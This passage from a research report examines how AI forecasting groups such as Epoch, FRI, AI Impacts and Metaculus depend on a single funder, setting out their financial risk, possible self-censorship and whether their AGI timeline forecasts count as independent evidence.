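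Reserves give a group time to look for a new funder. If a year's reserves give the single-funder group an even chance of finding one after a refusal, its annual risk of closing falls from 10% to 5%, and its chance of surviving five years rises from 59% to about 77%.

A shared funder also makes the groups more likely to fail together. If four groups each have a 59% chance of surviving five years and their risks are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives. If one decision determines whether they all survive or all fail, that chance is 59%. The events of 2026 fall between these two cases. The closure affected both FRI and Metaculus, but Epoch's support came from another budget and grew. The funder can evidently stop supporting one kind of forecasting and continue supporting others, so treating the four groups as a single risk would be too pessimistic.

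### Evidence from other nonprofits

Research on nonprofits in general supports diversifying revenue less strongly than the model with independent funders would suggest. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis found a small positive association between varied revenue and financial health. Chikoto and Neely found in 2014 that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue tended to build financial capacity faster.

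These findings are compatible if relying on one funder helps a group grow and having several helps it cope with losing one. Each new funder requires separate applications, reports and meetings, and a small group has few people to spare for them. Epoch's quick growth on one funder's money is consistent with the point about growth.

Neither finding is much help in judging whether Epoch or FRI should be worried, however. Much of this research, like some versions of the concentration index, compares types of revenue rather than individual funders. Cause and effect are also difficult to separate, because healthy organisations attract additional funders more easily. And the research usually measures financial health by something like reserves or growth, which can look excellent in the year before a dominant funder leaves.

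## Whether groups publish findings the funder may not welcome

A group that could lose most of its income if one grant isn't renewed has a reason not to displease its funder. It might withhold a result the funder would dislike, and readers of its published work would have no way of knowing. To look for such cases, we need some idea of what the funder would dislike.

### What would count as unwelcome

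The funder's beliefs about AI are fairly easy to establish because it published numerical estimates in the rules of its AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for essays that might change its views (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, gave estimates that ranged from about 10% to about 45% for the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 2043. The rules defined AGI, roughly, as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically valuable tasks. If AGI arrives by 2070, the judges put the chance that loss of control over it would destroy humanity or its long-term prospects at between about 5% and 50%.

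The staff's estimates vary so widely that most forecasts are close to somebody's view. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance by 2043 agrees with some of the judges and disagrees with others. Only an estimate outside the range, such as a 1% or a 90% chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, would contradict all of them. The low estimate is probably more awkward for the funder because it weakens the case for a large AI safety budget, while the high one is mostly an argument for spending more or spending it differently.

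Findings about the funder's strategy or reputation can be unwelcome to the funder's staff even if they agree with everything in the study about AI. For example, a study might conclude that the funder's AI grants had achieved little, or that its staff were poor forecasters.

### Suppression and self-censorship

A funder can suppress findings by threatening to end a grant, using a contract to block a report, or asking for changes to a draft. These actions leave evidence, such as emails, contract terms and witnesses. Self-censorship happens when a group drops, softens or never starts a piece of work because of how it expects the funder to react, even if the funder has said nothing. That expectation may be wrong, so a funder that sincerely likes criticism can still cause self-censorship if its grantees don't believe it.

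Some forms of self-censorship are easier to detect than others. If a group never starts a study because its funder might dislike the findings, there is almost no evidence of that choice. If it gets results but doesn't publish them, the data and drafts still exist, and sometimes the group had already announced the work. Readers can detect softened wording by comparing a paper's summary with its numbers. Dates can show that a group delayed publication, but most delays have ordinary causes.

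Forecasting groups have unusual scope to soften unwelcome findings, because the form of a question can change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds (one in so many) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A group that wanted to please a funder could choose the format that gave the more welcome answer without writing anything false. To its credit, FRI reported the effect in its own paper.

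Outsiders can only count what a group publishes. Suppose one group has two ideas for studies that its funder may dislike, and it publishes both. Another has ten such ideas, never starts six, softens two until nobody could object, and publishes the remaining two. Both groups have the same public record of dissent. That record is good evidence that the funder tolerated those two studies, but it contains no information about the second group's other eight ideas.

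### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's 2022 tournament is the best documented case of a forecasting group producing numbers that the funder's staff disagreed with. From June to October of that year, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects related to these threats. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

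Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and FRI offered prizes for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for the long-range questions FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. That made the sceptical estimates look more credible, but Hadshar warns against relying too much on these scores. The superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had discussed forecasts together at length.

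The table gives the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years. In the main tournament, "extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The conditional estimates come from a follow-up survey that fewer people answered after the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
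| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The conditional estimates are the closest match to the question the contest judges had answered. The superforecasters' 1% and 3% are both below the least worried judge's 5%, so it is reasonable to count their view as unwelcome. The experts' 6% and 7% are near the bottom of the judges' range. The judges' question was broader, since it covered any existential catastrophe from loss of control, with no deadline, while the conditional estimates were for extinction by a fixed date. That might explain the gap between 3% and 5%, but it can't easily explain a gap between 3% and 50%.

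The tournament's results were much more favorable to the funder's strategy, since people who thought the funder overestimated the danger from AI still wanted AI to get the largest share of additional money. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to avoid existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. They may have thought AI safety was short of money compared with, say, nuclear safety. When FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first.

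The funder was providing most of FRI's money when FRI published its report in July 2023. The announcement still put the superforecasters' lower estimates near the top and reported that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

The funder then gave FRI a separate $75,000 award for the report. Schukraft (2023) announced it in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, calling the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". On the grant's page, Open Philanthropy says only that it recognised the write-up. The award was about 1% of what FRI had already been promised, so its main value may have been to signal to other grantees that this kind of disagreement was safe. It may also have been good publicity for the funder.

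FRI's next renewal is better evidence than the prize of how the funder reacted to the tournament's results. This second large award, made in February 2025, was 60% bigger than the first and covered the same number of years. The funder's staff had known about the results for at least a year and a half by then, and a smaller grant would have been the obvious way to punish FRI quietly if they had wanted to.

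Still, the tournament was a fairly easy test of FRI's independence. FRI's staff were reporting other people's views, which is easier than telling a funder that they disagree with it. FRI had also finished collecting the forecasts before its first large award. Schukraft says the funder gave no money specifically for the tournament, though it had earlier paid Tetlock's team to plan one. So the case is good evidence that a dependent group will publish an unwelcome result it already has, but weaker evidence that it would start an unwelcome study.

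FRI's later work offers a little more evidence that it publishes findings its funder may not welcome. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why four months of discussion had changed so few minds. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. The evidence for this comes from the participants most worried about AI, who gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Many of the funder's staff are worried about AI, so this finding is closer to a criticism of people like them than a low median forecast is.

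The follow-up project the funder paid for did not win over the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported an expected narrowing of about one percentage point in the gap of roughly twenty between the sceptics and the worried group. The two sides were closer on whether AI would have severe effects of some kind over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

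In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what actually happened, while the experts had given 24.6%. FRI reported that accuracy on these short-run questions had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk, rather than saying that events had discredited the sceptics, which the funder would probably have liked to hear.

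The funder had respectable reasons to praise the tournament without acting on it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, and he thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. The blogger lowered his own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%, still far above either group's median. People at the funder could have reacted similarly, admiring the exercise and moving their estimates slightly.

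Funders also affected which questions FRI asked in the tournament. FRI left risks from engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders were concerned about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. It asked those questions in the survey afterwards, so forecasters didn't discuss them in teams as they did the others. FRI didn't name the funders, and Open Philanthropy may not have been among them. Their stated reason was safety, and they weren't trying to avoid an embarrassing answer. But the public knows about the change only because FRI disclosed it in a footnote.

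FRI also announced a post on the expected shape of AI progress, then dropped it without saying why. The reason was probably ordinary, since the full report was already public. Outsiders often see nothing more of unpublished work than a note that it was dropped.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

The contest paid people to disagree with the funder. Each essay had to address one of two questions that the judges had answered, on the arrival of AGI or the risk of catastrophe. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. An essay that simply agreed with the judges could do well on clarity but would have had trouble earning the other two-thirds.

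Open Philanthropy also kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not aim their essays at one person's beliefs. This was a sensible precaution against tailoring, which also affects grant applications. It only partly worked, because the rules said that the published work of Cotra, Karnofsky, Davidson and their colleague Joe Carlsmith broadly represented the panel's views. But under this scoring system, entrants who studied that work would mostly have been looking for something to argue against.

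There were 135 entries, and the winners did argue against it. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that people who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders should be demanding higher interest rates. Because rates were too low for that, they concluded that investors weren't expecting such AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities in which its good behaviour doesn't carry over.

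David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential risk. Zach Freitas-Groff and Alex Bates won the remaining two prizes, for work on quantifying AI risk.

In the online discussion of *Announcing the Winners*, Schukraft agreed that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was. He thought this unsurprising, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own views. Rewarding dissent can also get a funder into trouble with this audience. One reader was upset by the choice, which he took as a sign that the funder was losing interest in the problem just as it became urgent, and he asked for a clear statement of its actual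 views.

Several readers asked which arguments had changed the judges' minds, and by how much. Schukraft answered that the essays had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He had already warned in the announcement that the judges sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. So the funder's staff paid for the best objections they could find and largely kept their views. They may only reward dissent that has no consequences for them. But reasonable people also keep their views when they hear good arguments that they think are wrong, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

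The contest is a poor model of a grantee's position, because an outsider who writes one essay for a prize has no grant renewal to lose. The contest prizes and FRI's $75,000 together came to $300,000, about 3% of FRI's 2025 award. The rules also limited essays to the two questions about AI, so an essay arguing that Open Philanthropy had wasted its money on forecasting, or that its staff had too much power over the field, could not have won. The contest is good evidence that the funder wants to hear objections to its beliefs about AI, but it doesn't show whether the funder wants to hear objections to its grants or conduct.

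### Epoch and the departures to Mechanize

Epoch's case involves what its people did and said more than any result it published. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch and its associate director, left for Mechanize with three colleagues in spring 2025. Dyos (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company aimed to replace all human workers with AI. The funder has spent heavily on making AI safe, and some of the people it had paid for years to study AI were now trying to speed up its development.

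People worried about AI risk were angry, and some of them blamed Epoch as well as the founders of Mechanize. One critic asked whether Epoch's views had changed since it raised its money and, if so, whether it should return the unspent money or pass it on. Others concluded that funders should look at a group's values as well as its proposals. Defenders replied that Epoch existed to find out what was happening in AI, not to make it safe. They also said that the founders had been open about their doubts and that the funder had received the data and reports it paid for.

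If funders adopted the critics' remedies, a group whose research persuaded its staff that AI is less dangerous than they had thought might have to return two years of funding for saying so. The staff would then have a strong reason to keep the conclusion vague. The suggestions came from bystanders and don't show that the funder wanted anything similar. But they could still affect other grantees, who read the same discussions and have to guess how their own funder will react.

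During the argument, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that he favoured faster AI development so that people could benefit from it sooner. He said that these were his personal views and that opinions at Epoch varied. Even so, he publicly disagreed with the funder on one of its main concerns, although Epoch gets about 96% of its large disclosed gifts from that funder.

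In June 2025, Sevilla set out Epoch AI's official position, which is that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. Epoch will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public. It welcomes staff with different beliefs and expects some of them to leave and start organisations. If they want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it may negotiate a fair price with them.

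The funder's support grew afterwards. Epoch AI dates its $8.5 million grant to April 2025, the month Mechanize's launch made the news, so the funder may well have decided on it before the departures became public. The funder's 2026 grants to Epoch included $22.7 million in October, more than the $21.8 million in total that Epoch lists from the funder up to the end of 2025. An award that large would be very hard to explain if the funder had been punishing Epoch for the departures or for its director's opinions.

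The departures may still have had an effect. The list of grants gives amounts and dates, but not what Epoch and the funder said to each other before the money arrived. The funder may have disliked the episode and paid anyway because it needs the data. In that case Epoch's freedom would depend on being hard to replace, and a smaller group with less useful work couldn't count on the same treatment. The departures also removed several of the people at Epoch who were most doubtful about AI risk, though Sevilla stayed. Losing such people can make a group more agreeable to its funder without any censorship.

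Epoch's neutrality also makes it hard to tell whether it would publish conclusions the funder dislikes. Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good and recommends no policies, so it never has to publish a conclusion on the subjects where it would be most likely to offend the funder. It also can't flatter the funder on those subjects, and a data provider has good reasons to stay out of politics. Its measurements could still be unwelcome. If AI progress stalled for two years, Epoch's capabilities index would be among the first places to show it, and that would weaken the case for urgent spending on AI safety. Epoch says it will share what the data shows without tailoring it to a story. So far, the funder's chief executive has cited the index as a sign that progress was not slowing, so that promise hasn't been seriously tested.

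Epoch also asks, before it accepts commissioned work, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. That protects it against a client who wants to block or rewrite a report. It can't protect against a researcher who decides not to propose the report. (Epoch's best known lapse, telling FrontierMath contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, concerned a client and not the funder.)

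### What medicine and critics' own accounts add

Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors affect published results. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues showed how this can happen by comparing antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator with the articles in medical journals. Nearly all the successful trials had been published, while most of the others were either unpublished or published in a way that made them look successful. Manufacturers are an imperfect comparison for the funder. A drug company earns money when a trial goes well, and it often designs the trial and owns the data. The funder sells nothing, and it would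 waste its own money if it relied on flattering forecasts. But its staff have beliefs, reputations and past decisions to defend, which can influence people too. AI forecasting also has no register of planned studies, so nobody can repeat Turner's comparison to count the unpublished ones.

Without a register, the most direct evidence of self-censorship is what people say about themselves. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised research on existential risk in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear that donors in the effective altruism movement would stop supporting them or their institutions. They published anyway, and their account is of a feared loss of funding, not a grant that was withdrawn. It also concerns academics and a group of donors, not an AI forecasting group and the funder. Still, it suggests that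 people in a neighbouring field took the risk seriously enough to argue about it.

The three-year delay before the critic of forecasting published his post may be a milder case. By the time it appeared, the Forecasting Fund had closed and the argument was less likely to lead to anyone losing a grant. The timing fits a delay caused by worry about how people would react, but it fits at least as well with him being busy until he had a topical reason to finish the post.

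Accounts like these are biased. A forecasting group's staff know the most about self-censorship there, but as long as they hope for another grant, they have a reason both to withhold criticism and to deny withholding it. Former staff can speak more freely, but some will have grievances, and others will want to work in the field again. A lack of complaints from inside the four groups would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody there holds anything back.

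## Whether groups with one funder are separate sources of evidence

A group can publish everything it finds and still make the same mistake as other groups. Suppose a minister's adviser reads that Epoch, AI Impacts, FRI and Metaculus all expect human-level AI within a few decades, and counts this as four confirmations. If all four used the same faulty data, or adopted the same wrong assumption from their funder, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than four.

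Readers often meet AI forecasts in this form. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares what five types of expert think about when AGI will arrive, and reports that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. Perhaps all five saw the same real progress, or perhaps they influenced each other. (80,000 Hours is cautious about this, and considers none of the forecasts especially reliable.)

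### How much four agreeing groups are worth

Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of about the same size, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)r}$$

Here *r* describes mistakes in forecasts, not correlated funders' decisions. The table applies the formula to four groups. Its last column is for a reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim and for whom one supporting forecast would double the odds.

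| Correlation of errors (*r*) | Effective number of sources | Reader's confidence after four groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 68% |

With a single forecast the reader would be 67% confident, so at a correlation of 0.9 the other three groups add almost nothing. Adding more groups wouldn't help much either, because even at a correlation of 0.5 the effective number of independent forecasts stays below two however many groups join.

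Nobody has measured *r* for these four groups. Measuring it would require many questions that all four have answered and whose outcomes are known, and the date of AGI is not yet known. Agreement between the groups is no substitute for this measurement, because accurate and independent forecasters would agree too.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters' errors on AI are correlated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests. A newer example comes from FRI's regular surveys of its expert panel on AI. In spring 2026, FRI asked about METR's measure of the longest software task, in human working time, that AI systems complete at least 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports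 that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two forecasts were only 18 and 24 minutes higher, with more than seven months left. All three will probably turn out too low. They started from the same METR figure, and a shared funder seems an unlikely cause of an error that the general public also made.

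The effect of a shared funder is how much it adds to a correlation that would exist anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that the four groups' errors would have a correlation of 0.5 without the shared funder and 0.6 with it. The effective number of sources would then fall from 1.6 to 1.4. The groups could therefore be poor independent checks on each other mostly for reasons unrelated to funding.

### Shared people, models and data

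Personal ties are one such reason. The best documented tie between the funder and a group is that Cotra and Davidson sat on Epoch's board.

The groups also use some of the same people as forecasters. When FRI started its panel in 2025, Epoch was one of the best-represented organisations among the panel's 119 AI policy specialists. If Epoch's staff share a mistaken belief, for example about how fast computing power will grow, the error can affect both Epoch's own work and FRI's median.

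AI Impacts has a broader pool, since it invites everyone it can reach who has published at leading AI venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, says people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to answer. A handful of people had written to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But she thinks too few respondents work on safety to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the share from the AI safety community is probably smaller.

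Grace's second argument is better. Respondents who had thought little or very little about those impacts gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is strong evidence that overlap with the AI safety community did not produce the survey's best-known result. She doesn't report the same comparison for the dates respondents gave, so the evidence is weaker for timelines.

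Models can travel between groups too. Epoch's Direct Approach is a model for forecasting transformative AI, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes it as similar to the model that Cotra built at the funder. The main difference is that Epoch estimated the computing power needed from scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how AI systems improve with more computing power, rather than from biology. With its default inputs, Epoch's model gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. (Epoch's inputs extrapolated past trends and did not represent the considered view of its staff.)

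The same post compares those inputs with forecasts from FRI's tournament, which usefully shows where the forecasters and the trend lines disagree. But someone who puts FRI's numbers into Epoch's model gets a date that depends on both groups and on an approach developed at the funder. If that approach is wrong, for instance because computing power matters less than assumed, Cotra's date, Epoch's date and the combined date are all wrong for the same reason.

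Shared data can make even groups with different funders less separate than they look. Epoch AI lists a joint report with Stanford's AI Index on the cost of AI development. A journalist who finds a training cost in the AI Index and checks it against Epoch's figure may be looking up the same estimate twice. But sharing data also gives more people a chance to notice mistakes in it. If four groups each collected their own figures, their errors would be more independent but probably also more numerous.

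### Three dates for human-level AI

If the funder had imposed an answer on its grantees, their forecasts should be close together. They aren't especially close.

In April and May 2026, FRI's panel gave its latest AGI forecast. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

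AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest round of a survey that has also received money from the funder. It was published in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. In the 2016 round, the date was 2061.

On Metaculus, the community forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in July 2026.

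| Source | When people answered | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
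| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Some of the 18-year gap between the AGI forecasts of Metaculus and FRI's experts arises because their questions define AGI differently, rather than from disagreement about the future. FRI's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms those professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date also depends on when most panelists would agree that such a system exists, so they are partly forecasting their own future opinions.

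FRI's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, their even-odds date would be later. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, an unconditional 50% corresponds to a conditional 62.5%, which falls at about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

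AI Impacts' definition looks harder to meet than FRI's in most respects, because it requires AI to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Yet AI Impacts' respondents expected it to be met earlier. They also answered more than a year before FRI's panel, and earlier rounds of the survey suggest that they would give an even earlier date today. The difference in definitions therefore doesn't easily explain the gap between the two groups, which might come from who was asked. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published technical papers, whereas FRI's panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

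Wording can matter even more than the choice of respondents. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for automating every occupation is 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task, although the two events sound almost the same. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap was wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

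The survey results also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts has published a reanalysis with open-source code, so outsiders can at least see how other choices would change the dates.

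Members of each group also disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

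The spread is still evidence against the funder having imposed a single answer. A funder that wanted one would presumably first have made its grantees ask the same question, but they use three different definitions. It would also have had to influence many outsiders, since AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, and anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

The dates don't match the funder's published beliefs particularly well either. Metaculus and AI Impacts are now more confident of early arrival than even the most confident judge in its 2023 contest, who gave AGI about a 45% chance by January 2043. (Early dates help the case for urgent spending on AI safety, so this isn't evidence that the two groups defied anyone.)

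Grace thinks the survey's staff have little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. This is only partly reassuring, since money might be easy to find because a funder likes the results. Her stronger argument is that much of the money goes to respondents, about $50 each, to make the sample less biased, and it would be peculiar to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the survey on purpose. AI Impacts has also kept almost all its questions the same since 2016. The funder's first grant to the group came in December of that year, so it is unlikely to have influenced the wording of the questions.

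Forecasts can differ widely, however, even when their errors are correlated. Each group's error has a part that all the groups share and a part of its own, and the spread reflects only the second. The three main dates, 2032, 2042 and 2050, have a standard deviation of about nine years, whether AGI arrives in 2029 and they are all too late or it arrives in 2090 and they are all too early. If the shared error is typically also nine years, *r* is 0.5 and the three groups count as 1.5 independent sources. If it is typically 27 years, *r* is 0.9 and they count as 1.1. The three dates are consistent with both cases.

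These surveys probably share some errors because they all ask people who chose to work on or follow AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. That problem would remain even if each survey had a different funder.

### A group that others pay for

The AI Futures Project is a useful comparison because most of its known money comes from sources other than the shared funder. It says it relies mainly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In September 2025, it reported a recent grant of $1.44 million from that fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). It didn't name the private donors, who gave about two-thirds of that money, so some of them could be people the shared funder advises.

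Its best known work, *AI 2027*, was published in April 2025 and describes in detail a scenario in which AGI arrives within a few years. The project has said that it isn't confident AGI will come by 2027 or soon after, so the title is not its median forecast. Still, the scenario is far faster than the median view of FRI's experts. In this tiny sample, the source of a group's money is a poor guide to its date. FRI and Metaculus are both grantees of the funder, but Metaculus's 2032 is closer to 2027 than to 2050.

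The AI Futures Project is also less independent than its accounts suggest. Both it and Epoch have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eli Lifland, one of the project's research leads, co-founded Sage, which the funder has supported. Thomas Larsen, its other research lead, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once handled grants for AI Impacts. Its chief of staff, Nicole Sanna, previously worked at Sentinel Bio, another of Epoch's donors. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a testimonial for the research organisation Forethought, calling it "basically a spiritual successor" to two research groups, one of them the funder's own worldview investigations team. These ties don't make Kokotajlo's forecasts wrong, but if the AI Futures Project and Epoch agree on something, a reader shouldn't treat them as unconnected sources.

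A poll by the news site Cybernews comes from further outside the funder's circle. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of the 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. About two-thirds thus thought AGI was already here or expected it by 2031, which is earlier than any of the three dates from the funder's grantees. The poll is small, and its definition of AGI requires only the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It is weak evidence about AGI, but it does count against the idea that only people close to the funder expect AGI soon.

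### The circle between forecasts and grants

The funder chooses which forecasting groups to support, then consults their forecasts when it decides what to support next. Muehlhauser used Epoch's reports in an updated analysis of AI timelines, and Berger cited both Epoch and FRI in his 2026 letter. Coefficient Giving lists tournaments on questions relevant to its other focus areas among the work that the Forecasting Fund supported. It hasn't said that its grantees' forecasts decided any particular grant, so how much they influence its decisions is unknown.

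A funder's choice of groups can produce false confirmation even if everyone is honest. Imagine nine equally good groups whose median dates for AGI are 2030, 2035 and so on up to 2070, with an average of 2050. A funder that expects AGI in 2040 finds the five groups closest to its own view the most sensible and funds them. Their dates run from 2030 to 2050 and average 2040. The funder takes this as confirmation and moves more money into work that only makes sense if AGI comes soon. No group changed its forecast to please the funder, but the funder wrongly treated the five as a fair sample of the nine.

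The funder's actual choices look less circular than those in the example above, since it renewed FRI's funding after the 2022 tournament and paid for a panel whose experts now give 2050. But the applicants it turned down are unknown, and in the example the problem comes entirely from the four groups that got nothing.

A funder also has good reasons to rely on its grantees. It presumably paid for their work because it thought they would forecast well, and ignoring that work would be wasteful. Relying on them is riskiest for questions about distant events, because no result will arrive in time to correct a shared mistake. Questions with quick answers are safer. If Epoch miscounts data centres, or FRI's panel misjudges what AI can do by December, an outsider can find out within months, and the funder can then put less trust in the long-range forecasts that relied on the same assumptions.

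## Ways of reducing dependence and what each costs

If sharing a funder makes the groups more likely to make the same mistakes, they could reduce that risk by finding more funders. But raising money takes staff time, and every new donor or client has interests of its own, so a group could be better off with one good funder than with several worse ones.

### The case for one large funder

Coefficient Giving knows more about AI forecasting than almost any other donor could. Its staff wrote some of the best-known AI forecasts, so they can judge a plan for tracking computing power themselves. A donor new to the field would need an adviser, and that adviser might well work at Coefficient Giving.

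The funder also attaches few conditions to its money. On Epoch AI's list of gifts, about 7% of the funder's money has a stated purpose, compared with 21% of the money from everyone else, including $100,000 from Girish Sastry for research on robotics. The 21% comes from only a few gifts, but it suggests that Epoch would be less free to choose its work if many smaller donors replaced the funder.

Dealing with one donor takes less time than dealing with several. Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff in 2025, so each person assigned to donors instead of research would be nearly 5% of its staff. The funder also has no product whose test scores it wants to improve, unlike an AI company.

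This case holds only if the funder is a good judge of which questions matter, because nobody else has enough money to make up for its mistakes. The funder also has to be patient, and grantees have to believe that it will tolerate bad news. FRI's renewal after the 2022 tournament is decent evidence that it will. However, the Forecasting Fund closed after about two years, with only weeks of warning for applicants, which is evidence that the funder isn't patient.

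Coefficient Giving appealed for more AI safety donors in October 2025, just before it took that name. It said that other donors could correct its "blind spots", and that it had sometimes wished other funders had made different bets from its own.

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the EA Forum, goes further, objecting that one program officer's uncertain decision can settle whether a grantee survives. It also describes strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand evidence that organisations anticipate the funder's reaction, which outsiders rarely see. But any organisation would think about its biggest donor, and asking the question doesn't mean it dropped a plan.

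The case for a single funder is therefore fairly good while a large grant lasts, and much weaker as the grant runs out.

### Longer grants and reserves

Longer grants address that weakness most directly, and they need not cost the funder more, since it may well have renewed the shorter ones anyway. In the survival model, a three-year grant helped a single-funder group about as much as two extra funders would. A researcher with three years of funding left also has time to start a study, publish an awkward result and answer critics before the renewal decision, though this protection shrinks as the grant runs down.

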